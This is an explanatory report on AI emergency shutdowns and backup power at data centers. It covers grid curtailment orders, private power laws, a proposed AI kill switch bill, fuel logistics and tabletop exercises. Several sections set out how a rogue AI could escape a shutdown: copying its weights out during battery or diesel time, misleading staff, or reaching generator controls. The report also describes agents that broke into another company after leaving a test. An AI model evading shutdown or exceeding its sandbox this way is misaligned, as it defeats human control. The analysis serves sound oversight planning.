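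The commission nevertheless required the new data center to "fully disconnect from the ERCOT system" on instruction, with an hour's notice where practicable. It reasoned that if only one data center left the grid, the other would absorb the wind farm's output and none of it would reach the public. Crusoe argued that shutting down in 30 minutes could damage servers and destroy data, but the commission treated this as a commercial risk the company had accepted in exchange for a faster connection.

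Crusoe's complaint suggests that some of the computing would stop, because the wind farm's output has to go to the public and the site may not have enough backup. But the order, which is meant to make data centers easier to disconnect, may also make them harder to halt by giving developers a reason to buy more backup. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that the arrangement "now essentially requires full backup capacity." White & Case thinks the 30-minute rule could encourage long-duration storage and fully islanded microgrids (private grids with no outside connection). The wider site already has 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction.

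### The Energy Department's emergency orders

In January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright offered grid operators emergency orders that would let them call on data centers' backup generators. ERCOT asked for one and got it the same day. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* (2026) authorized ERCOT to direct backup generation at data centers and other large sites "to operate as a last resort" before or during the highest level of grid emergency, when utilities start cutting off ordinary customers.

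The order allows computing to continue and requires the backup generators to run. ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order Affecting Certain Customers* (2026) directs each customer, once instructed, to switch promptly to its backup and serve its own demand with it. A data center that turned off its computers instead would relieve the grid just as well, but it would not be following the text. The order is a poor model for an AI shutdown because it requires data centers to replace the grid power they give up.

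According to its notice, ERCOT would email the instruction only to the customer and did not intend the local utility to do anything, even if the customer ignored the email. The utility could still disconnect the customer along with others during ordinary load shedding.

The Department of Energy later issued similar orders for other regions. In May, PJM asked for authority to make data centers rely on their backup "rather than grid power" during unusual heat, when it expected reserves to fall below 5,800 MW. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) granted this and let PJM call on its transmission and distribution companies to help carry it out. This arrangement is stronger than the one in Texas because those companies control the breakers. PJM received another such order as late as September 1, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

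Grid operators seem to have used these powers rarely, if at all. Bisnow reports that data centers in the PJM and ERCOT regions did not have to start their generators during the January storm. The closest recorded case was on July 2, when, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), the evening peak "nearly compelled" PJM to give the instruction. So there is little evidence of how quickly data centers would obey a real instruction or how many would refuse.

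The orders could also weaken one of the legal limits on how long a site can run on diesel. Operators must follow environmental rules as far as feasible, but federal law protects them if complying with an order forces them to exceed an emissions limit. Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, warns that this could expose communities to dangerous emissions. Senate Bill 6, by contrast, states that its backup provision does not authorize any violation of emissions limits.

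The same federal law applies to emergencies in the electricity supply and lets the secretary require "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity. An order to stop consuming electricity does not fit easily under any of these. The secretary might try to order a utility to deliver the power to someone else, but that would again only disconnect the site from the grid.

Another section of the Federal Power Act comes closer. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure to take emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. The possible triggers include a malicious electronic attack that endangers the grid. Such an attack by an AI system might qualify, but stealing money or helping to design a weapon would not.

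### Private plants outside the utility's reach

The Texas and federal powers matter most for sites that take power from the grid. An off-grid data center has no load for ERCOT to shed and no grid connection to lose. FERC's new terms for co-located customers have the same limit. According to *Data Center Private Power* (Farney, 2026), utilities and regulators are still working out where private power ends and the public system begins.

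Several states have made private supply easier. Ohio's House Bill 15, which Governor Mike DeWine signed in May 2025, lets large business customers get electricity from a private plant on their own or adjacent land, without using a utility's wires. The law covers "mercantile" customers, a category with a threshold of 700,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The 100 MW cluster would far exceed that threshold, using 876 million kilowatt-hours a year.

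Power plants of 50 MW or more still need approval from Ohio's Power Siting Board, even if they serve a single customer. The board can attach conditions to its approval, so it could in principle require a way for outsiders to shut the plant down in an emergency. It would have to do this before construction, while the developer still needs its approval.

Other states have passed similar laws. A 2025 Utah law lets customers of 100 MW or more buy power from private suppliers when the utility cannot serve them on acceptable terms. New Hampshire exempted off-grid electricity providers from regulation as public utilities. West Virginia limited the power of counties and cities to apply zoning and noise rules to certain data centers and the microgrids that supply them. These laws are meant to attract investment and spare other customers the cost of new power lines. As a side effect, they remove a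 state-regulated company that could have cut the power by opening a breaker.

Regulators elsewhere are asking data centers to bring their own power. Ireland's energy regulator, for example, requires new data centers to provide generation or storage that can run on demand. This helps the grid through a shortage, but it also gives the data centers a way to run without the grid.

Some officials have authority over private plants, though for other purposes. Air regulators can enforce permits, but the head of Virginia's agency said he could not stop the diesel generators at VA2 during an emergency. Courts can order a plant to shut down, but the NAACP's suit against xAI went more than six months without a decision on whether the turbines had to stop.

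State disaster laws are broader. The Texas Disaster Act lets the governor commandeer private property when necessary to cope with a natural or man-made disaster, as long as the state pays compensation. This is one of the few existing powers that could apply to a data center's grid connection, private plant and computers together. Nobody seems to have used such a power against a data center, and the operator would surely challenge it in court.

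### Bills on ordering a shutdown

Congress is considering a more direct approach, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the government order an AI company to shut down its model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The bill covers an AI system if it took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and the company offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

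The bill would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. If a "covered incident" occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these or other proportionate steps. Such incidents include loss of control, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

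A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and its activity records, then confirm that it had complied. The government would verify compliance by audit, remote data or on-site inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

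An operator that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. At Thomas's revenue figure for AI data centers, a 100 MW cluster earns about $3 million a day, so the fine would far exceed what the operator gained by continuing. A 1 GW site earns about $30 million a day and could pay the fine out of revenue. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably matter more than the fine.

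The bill does not mention electricity, and it gives the government no power over utilities, gas suppliers, data center landlords or backup generators. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that the "switch" is a set of technical steps that the AI company itself would take, and that the law would still rely on AI companies to cooperate. A company that had lost control of its software might be unable to comply, and the bill provides no second step, such as an order to whoever runs the building, which may be a different company. At Stargate Abilene, for instance, the company that uses the chips neither owns them nor built the site.

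The bill's definition of an incident leaves another gap. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation. The exclusion might not have applied, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A company could still argue that the test was continuing. A one-sentence amendment could settle the question. Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill this year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

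In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate data centers of 1 MW or more as essential services, or 10 MW or more if a company runs them only for its own use. It would also let a minister direct a regulated company to act when a threat to its network and information systems endangers national security. The bill applies to data centers whatever their source of power, so a direction could in principle cover their generators too. However, the bill is meant to keep essential systems running through cyberattacks, and using it to halt a data center would stretch that purpose.

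British ministers might have a firmer legal basis in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious harm to people. These regulations can deal with private property and lapse after 30 days at most, though ministers can make new ones.

### Extending the duty to private power

Some people who work on AI safety argue that emergency curtailment should apply to private generation as well as grid power, because a grid-based control loses much of its value if a site can avoid it by starting its own plant. They also want governments to consider a safety review for large private plants and closer oversight of fuel contracts and backup power. They see energy policy as an additional layer of protection that might still work when software controls fail, and few of them think it could make AI safe by itself.

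Grid rules limit the power that crosses the utility's meter, so under Senate Bill 6 the cluster can satisfy an instruction by running 34 diesel generators. Extending the duty to cover halting computing would require a limit on the power that reaches the computers, whatever its source. The site would need meters at its computing halls, and the cluster would have to switch off chips to comply.

A tariff from Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, shows how strict such a limit could be. On two hours' notice, cryptocurrency miners must cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak, for up to 300 hours a year. The same terms would cut the 100 MW cluster to 5 MW. But the tariff covers only electricity from the utility, so a miner with its own generator could keep running, as a data center in Texas could.

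Requiring sites to disclose their on-site power would be easier than giving an authority control over it. Senate Bill 6 already makes large new customers tell their utility about their on-site backup, and the utility must pass this on to ERCOT. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect, which will cover how each project plans to get its power and who controls it. Similar rules could cover off-grid sites through their air permits or siting approvals. An authority would then know before an emergency how many generators a site has, how much fuel it holds and whom to call.

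One serious objection is that governments could abuse a power to halt data centers. The same kind of order that stops a dangerous model could take a newspaper offline before an election or punish a company that had displeased the government. Detailed reports on who uses which computers could also enable surveillance. Supporters therefore propose clear triggers, standards of evidence, time limits and independent review. The Lieu–Moran bill includes some of these safeguards, such as a report to Congress after each order, but the official who gives the order also decides the first appeal. A stricter law might require a judge to approve each order within a day or two, which would add a check without delaying the shutdown.

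A second problem is that a cloud data center can host hospital records, payment systems and emergency dispatch along with an AI model, and cutting its power would stop all of them. The Energy Department's orders exempt generators at hospitals, 911 centers, water plants and similar facilities. But a hospital's software may run in a commercial data center miles away, and it is unclear whether the exemption would protect that building. The Lieu–Moran bill asks officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules. Clusters that only train AI models are much easier to stop safely. At mixed sites, separate electrical zones for AI and essential services would help, but operators would have to plan them before construction.

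Cost is a weaker objection, at least for a duty that authorities rarely invoke. The 100 MW cluster loses roughly $114,000 to $137,000 in revenue for each hour it is idle. Two shutdown tests a year, each idling the cluster for four hours, would cost about $1 million, or 0.1% of annual revenue. The hardware damage that Crusoe warns about could raise that figure, though an orderly shutdown should do less harm than a sudden one. A law that covered only one country or state might also push developers elsewhere, which could cost that place far more than the tests.

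Hackers or a hostile state could use a remotely operated switch to shut down hundreds of data centers at once. A capable AI system might also try to disable it. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to infect the safety controllers designed to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia before an accident. A hand-operated switch at the site would be much harder to attack from a distance, but somebody would have to get there first, and the data center's operator would have to let them in.

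## When the delay changes the outcome

On-site power rarely makes a cluster unstoppable, but it can delay a halt by days. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the idea that people can simply switch off a dangerous AI assumes they can identify the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. How much time they have depends on what the system is doing. An extra day on diesel might make no difference to a training run, but it could give a model enough time to copy itself elsewhere.

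### The 100 MW cluster after the grid is cut

The table shows what would happen to the 100 MW cluster with different kinds of on-site power if the utility opened its connection.

| Power on the site | First minutes | How long the computing can continue |
|---|---|---|
| No backup for the AI chips | The chips stop, or run briefly on any stored energy | Seconds or minutes |
| UPS only | Batteries carry the computers | About 5 minutes, or 10 at half load |
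| Diesel, no deliveries | Generators take over after about a minute | 1 to 3 days at full load, or a week or more at a tenth of the computing |
| Diesel, with deliveries | Same | Weeks, with a slow loss of capacity if nobody repairs the engines |
| Gas plant that can run alone | The plant keeps running, with batteries covering any gap | As long as gas arrives and staff maintain the plant |
| Same plant, with its gas cut off too | The plant runs on gas left in the pipe | About 2 hours, plus 1 to 3 days if the site has diesel |
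| Large reactor next door, with the whole plant cut off from the grid | The reactor trips and the site switches to batteries | Same as diesel |

Adding diesel generators to a site that has only a UPS makes the delay roughly 300 to 900 times longer, even without fuel deliveries. The most important thing for an authority to learn about a grid-connected site is therefore whether generators back up its AI chips. If the site has its own gas plant, the authority also needs to know whether the plant can run without the grid. A small reactor that could do so might power the cluster for years, but nobody has built one for a data center.

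### What the cluster could do in the meantime

A large training run takes months, so a short delay in halting it allows little extra training. If the run takes 90 days, one to three more days on diesel would complete another 1 to 3% of it, while two weeks with fuel deliveries would complete about 16%. A few percent could matter if the model was close to gaining a dangerous ability, but in most cases an authority could accept the delay. The authority would still have to secure the saved checkpoints, because the operator could use them to resume the run at another site.

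A finished model that is already causing harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack, can cause more every hour it runs. A limited fuel supply is a weak constraint on such a model, because a tenth of the cluster could keep it running for about six days on the fuel the full cluster would use in one. The model might also keep running at another site.

The delay matters most if the model could copy itself to computers elsewhere. The time this takes is:

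copying time in seconds = size of the model in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes. The whole model is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

| Delay before the cluster stops | Slowest connection that could copy the model out in time |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 530 gigabits per second |
| 5 minutes | 53 gigabits per second |
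| 1 day | 0.19 gigabits per second |
| 3 days | 0.06 gigabits per second |

Many home broadband connections are faster than the last figure. Large data centers often have outside connections of hundreds of gigabits per second, so even five minutes of battery power could be enough to copy a model out unless the operator limits outgoing traffic. A power cut would also warn a model that could read the building's sensors. If copying is the main worry, disconnecting the network is therefore more urgent than disconnecting the power.

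Gruetzemacher calls the critical phase the "self-exfiltration window", when a highly capable system has begun to operate independently but has not yet spread, so it still depends on computers that people can identify. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centers. They think finding every copy could be effectively impossible once copies are running on many personal computers.

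A copy also needs hardware to run on. The 2-terabyte model would fill the memory of at least 25 H100 chips, which it would probably have to rent or steal. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could make this harder by checking their customers' identities.

### If the operator cooperates

A cooperative operator can stop a cluster without the utility's help. Its staff can stop the jobs, switch off the servers and prevent the generators from starting. On-site power can even help by keeping the cooling, lights and cameras on while staff shut the machines down in sequence and save the activity logs.

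Most of the delay then comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. OpenAI allows its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, which is six times as long as a typical UPS lasts but only 2% of a day on diesel. Earlier detection could save far more time. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If staff acted on a warning that early, the type of backup power would hardly matter.

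*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two forms of emergency shutdown. The operator could unplug the whole data center from its primary and backup power supplies, or unplug only particular chips or servers. Unplugging only the AI servers would spare any hospital records or payment systems in the same building.

An authority would also want to confirm that the machines had stopped. If a whole data center had to shut down, inspectors could measure the site's power draw, provided they knew about its on-site generation. Thermal imaging might also work. If only certain servers had to be shut down, inspectors would probably need cameras or site visits to check.

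### If the operator has lost control of its software

In this case, the staff want to stop the cluster but can't trust the computers they would normally use to do it, so they need switches that work without those computers. A hand-operated breaker usually does, but a command sent through the building's management system may not. A rogue AI (one that operates outside human control) might also mislead the staff, for example by sending a message that the alarm is only a drill.

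Gruetzemacher wants emergency shutdown mechanisms to fail safe, meaning that the system disconnects by default if the mechanism is compromised. Backup power does the opposite by keeping the machines running, which protects a hospital's records but hinders people trying to stop an AI. The operator therefore needs a shutdown procedure that covers every power source and prevents an automatic restart.

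The time needed to stop equipment by hand also depends on how many technicians are on site. If it takes two minutes to reach and stop each of the cluster's 34 generators, one technician would need more than an hour, while six would need about 12 minutes. A site might have fewer than six technicians on duty at night. Disconnecting the outside network would probably take fewer people, so it makes sense to do that first if the model might copy itself to outside computers.

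Sites without backup power for their AI chips are the easiest to stop in this situation, because the utility can cut the power from outside and the rogue AI has no generators to start.

### If the operator refuses

If an operator refuses to shut down a site that has its own power, authorities have to cut its grid connection and also either stop its fuel supply or enter the building.

Deliveries to a diesel site would be hard to hide, because the cluster needs about 20 road tankers a day. Authorities could order fuel companies to stop serving the site, and most companies would have little reason to defy the order. The cluster would then have only the fuel in its tanks. If the site has a gas plant, authorities would need to give a similar order to the pipeline company.

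Entering the site could be faster than waiting for the fuel to run out. Police with a court order could reach many sites within hours, and technicians with them could stop the machines however much fuel was left. Stored fuel matters most if the operator blocks the entrance or a court takes days to issue the order. If the site is in another country, the authorities might have no legal power over it or its fuel suppliers.

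Even a successful shutdown might not take the model away from the operator. The model's two terabytes fit on a drive smaller than a phone, and one day on diesel is more than enough time to copy them. The company would still lose the use of 100 MW of computing, which is much harder to replace. A delayed shutdown can therefore stop a large training run or reduce a service when an operator refuses to comply, but it can't be relied on to contain the model.

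### How long governments might take to decide

The time a data center can run on diesel may be short compared with the time a government needs to work out what is happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organization RAND. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers during a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they didn't know who was responsible. One week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

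The participants wanted to know who the attacker was because their response depended on it. If China was responsible, they would prepare for a military confrontation, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

If authorities took that step on the first day by cutting off grid power and fuel deliveries, most diesel-backed sites running at full load would stop within the week. If they waited a week for proof, the wait would delay the shutdown more than the diesel would. In the exercise, the agents had spread widely by the end of the week, so stopping a few clusters then would not have solved the problem.

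Participants also wanted ways to shut down specific systems without shutting down everything, a list of the infrastructure to unplug first, and estimates of the economic and social harm their emergency measures would cause. Many doubted that the government could carry out a large, coordinated shutdown. The exercises lasted two hours and used an extreme scenario, so they are better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work.

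*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, finds that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures, and warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. A data center that runs on diesel for a day after losing grid power could give the AI more time to gain that control.

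### Ten gigawatts on diesel

A government might want to disconnect many sites at once. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too big for measures at one data center would probably involve far more than two or three, because it would mean that AI systems were coordinating or running in many places. Suppose the sites draw 10 GW in total, as much as 100 of the 100 MW clusters. If they all ran on diesel, they would burn:

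10,000,000 kW × 0.07 gallons per kWh × 24 hours = 16.8 million gallons a day

That is 400,000 barrels. In recent years, Americans have used roughly 4 million barrels a day of distillate, the group of fuels that includes diesel and heating oil. The data centers would therefore raise national demand by about a tenth, enough to push up prices for truckers, farmers and homes with oil heating. The country could probably supply the extra fuel for a while by drawing on stocks and reducing exports.

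Local deliveries would be harder. The sites would need about 2,000 tanker loads a day, or around 670 trucks making three trips a day each. Supplying just the 3.8 GW that left PJM's grid in July 2026, most of it in one part of Virginia, would take about 760 loads a day and keep 5 to 11 loading racks in use around the clock. Some sites would probably run short while others with better contracts or fuller tanks kept running.

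Without deliveries, the sites would run out of fuel and stop at different times over several days. An AI that could move its work between sites might continue on those that lasted longest. Cutting grid power alone would leave it a large but shrinking amount of computing, so the authorities would also need to disconnect the networks between sites and stop fuel deliveries to all of them.

Authorities couldn't safely disconnect all 10 GW at once either, because the voltage would jump, as it did in Virginia in July after a much smaller loss of load. Grid operators would need to remove the load in stages while power plants reduced their output.

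### Blacking out a region

Blacking out a whole region would be a poor way to stop data centers with backup power. In a region that uses 5,000 MW, including the 100 MW cluster, a blackout would cut off 49 MW from other users for every megawatt it cut from the cluster, and the cluster's diesel generators would replace its share in about a minute.

Homes and clinics without generators would lose power immediately. People who depend on electric medical equipment at home would be in danger within hours. Mobile phone networks would start to fail as the batteries at their masts ran down, just when officials needed to reach the public. Hospitals generally have emergency generators, but they would compete with the data centers for diesel. Long outages can also kill people through cold or heat. In February 2021, many Texans lost power for days during a winter storm. State health officials attributed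 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from hypothermia.

The authorities would have to cut power to the region for at least one to three days to stop a typical diesel-backed site. Even the Iberian blackout of 2025 was too short for that. An off-grid site like VA2 would not lose power.

A blackout has one advantage over disconnecting a single site, since it also cuts power to fuel terminals and some gas pipeline compressors. Data centers might then find it harder to get diesel or gas. But hospitals and water plants need the same fuel, and authorities could get a similar result by ordering suppliers to stop deliveries to specific data centers.

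Backup generators matter less if an AI has spread to ordinary computers, since most of these have none. Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the grid in that case as an idea for further research, but say it is unclear whether it could work. Desktops would stop at once and laptops within hours. However, the AI could keep running in any region that still had power, or survive as stored copies that people later restarted.

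*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) studies responses to an AI that has spread around the world. It leaves out cutting power to data centers because that is too local, but says such measures are probably an important part of a wider strategy. It does study detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions.

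The pulse has much the same drawback as a blackout. Vermeer notes that buildings would shield the electronics inside them, perhaps especially in large computing facilities, while the power grid could suffer severe damage. He argues that such a measure makes sense only if it harms the AI's ability to act more than it harms people's ability to respond. A regional blackout does badly on that test when data centers have their own power.

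### The case for a crude lever

People who favor energy-based controls reply that a partial measure can still help as one of several layers. Software controls may fail because a dangerous AI can manipulate the software around it. Electricity depends on physical equipment and people in other organizations, so a failure in the software would not necessarily spread to the power controls. The AI would also have to secure fuel, cooling, repairs and staff before it could safely act against people. Each would take time and give someone a chance to notice.

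Gruetzemacher argues that credible ways to contain an AI make a takeover harder to plan and more likely to fail, which may deter a system that weighs its chances. But the threat of a shutdown could also encourage it to copy itself before anyone became suspicious. Limits on outgoing network traffic would therefore make a power cut more useful.

On-site power weakens the argument that the AI would have to secure all these things itself. At a site with a gas plant, spare parts and a maintenance crew, the operator has already secured many of them for commercial reasons. The AI might only need to keep the staff from realizing that anything was wrong.

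The value of the extra layer depends on whether it fails at the same time as the others:

chance that both fail = chance that software controls fail × chance that the power cut fails when they do

Suppose software controls fail in 10 out of 100 incidents, and cutting the power fails half the time whether or not the software controls have failed. Both would then fail in only 5 incidents, so the option to cut power would be well worth having. But suppose the AI has also reached the generator controls in most of the incidents where the software controls fail, so that cutting the power fails in 9 of those 10. The power cut would then add very little. Hand-operated switches and regular drills could bring a site closer to the first case, at a small cost compared with what the cluster earns.
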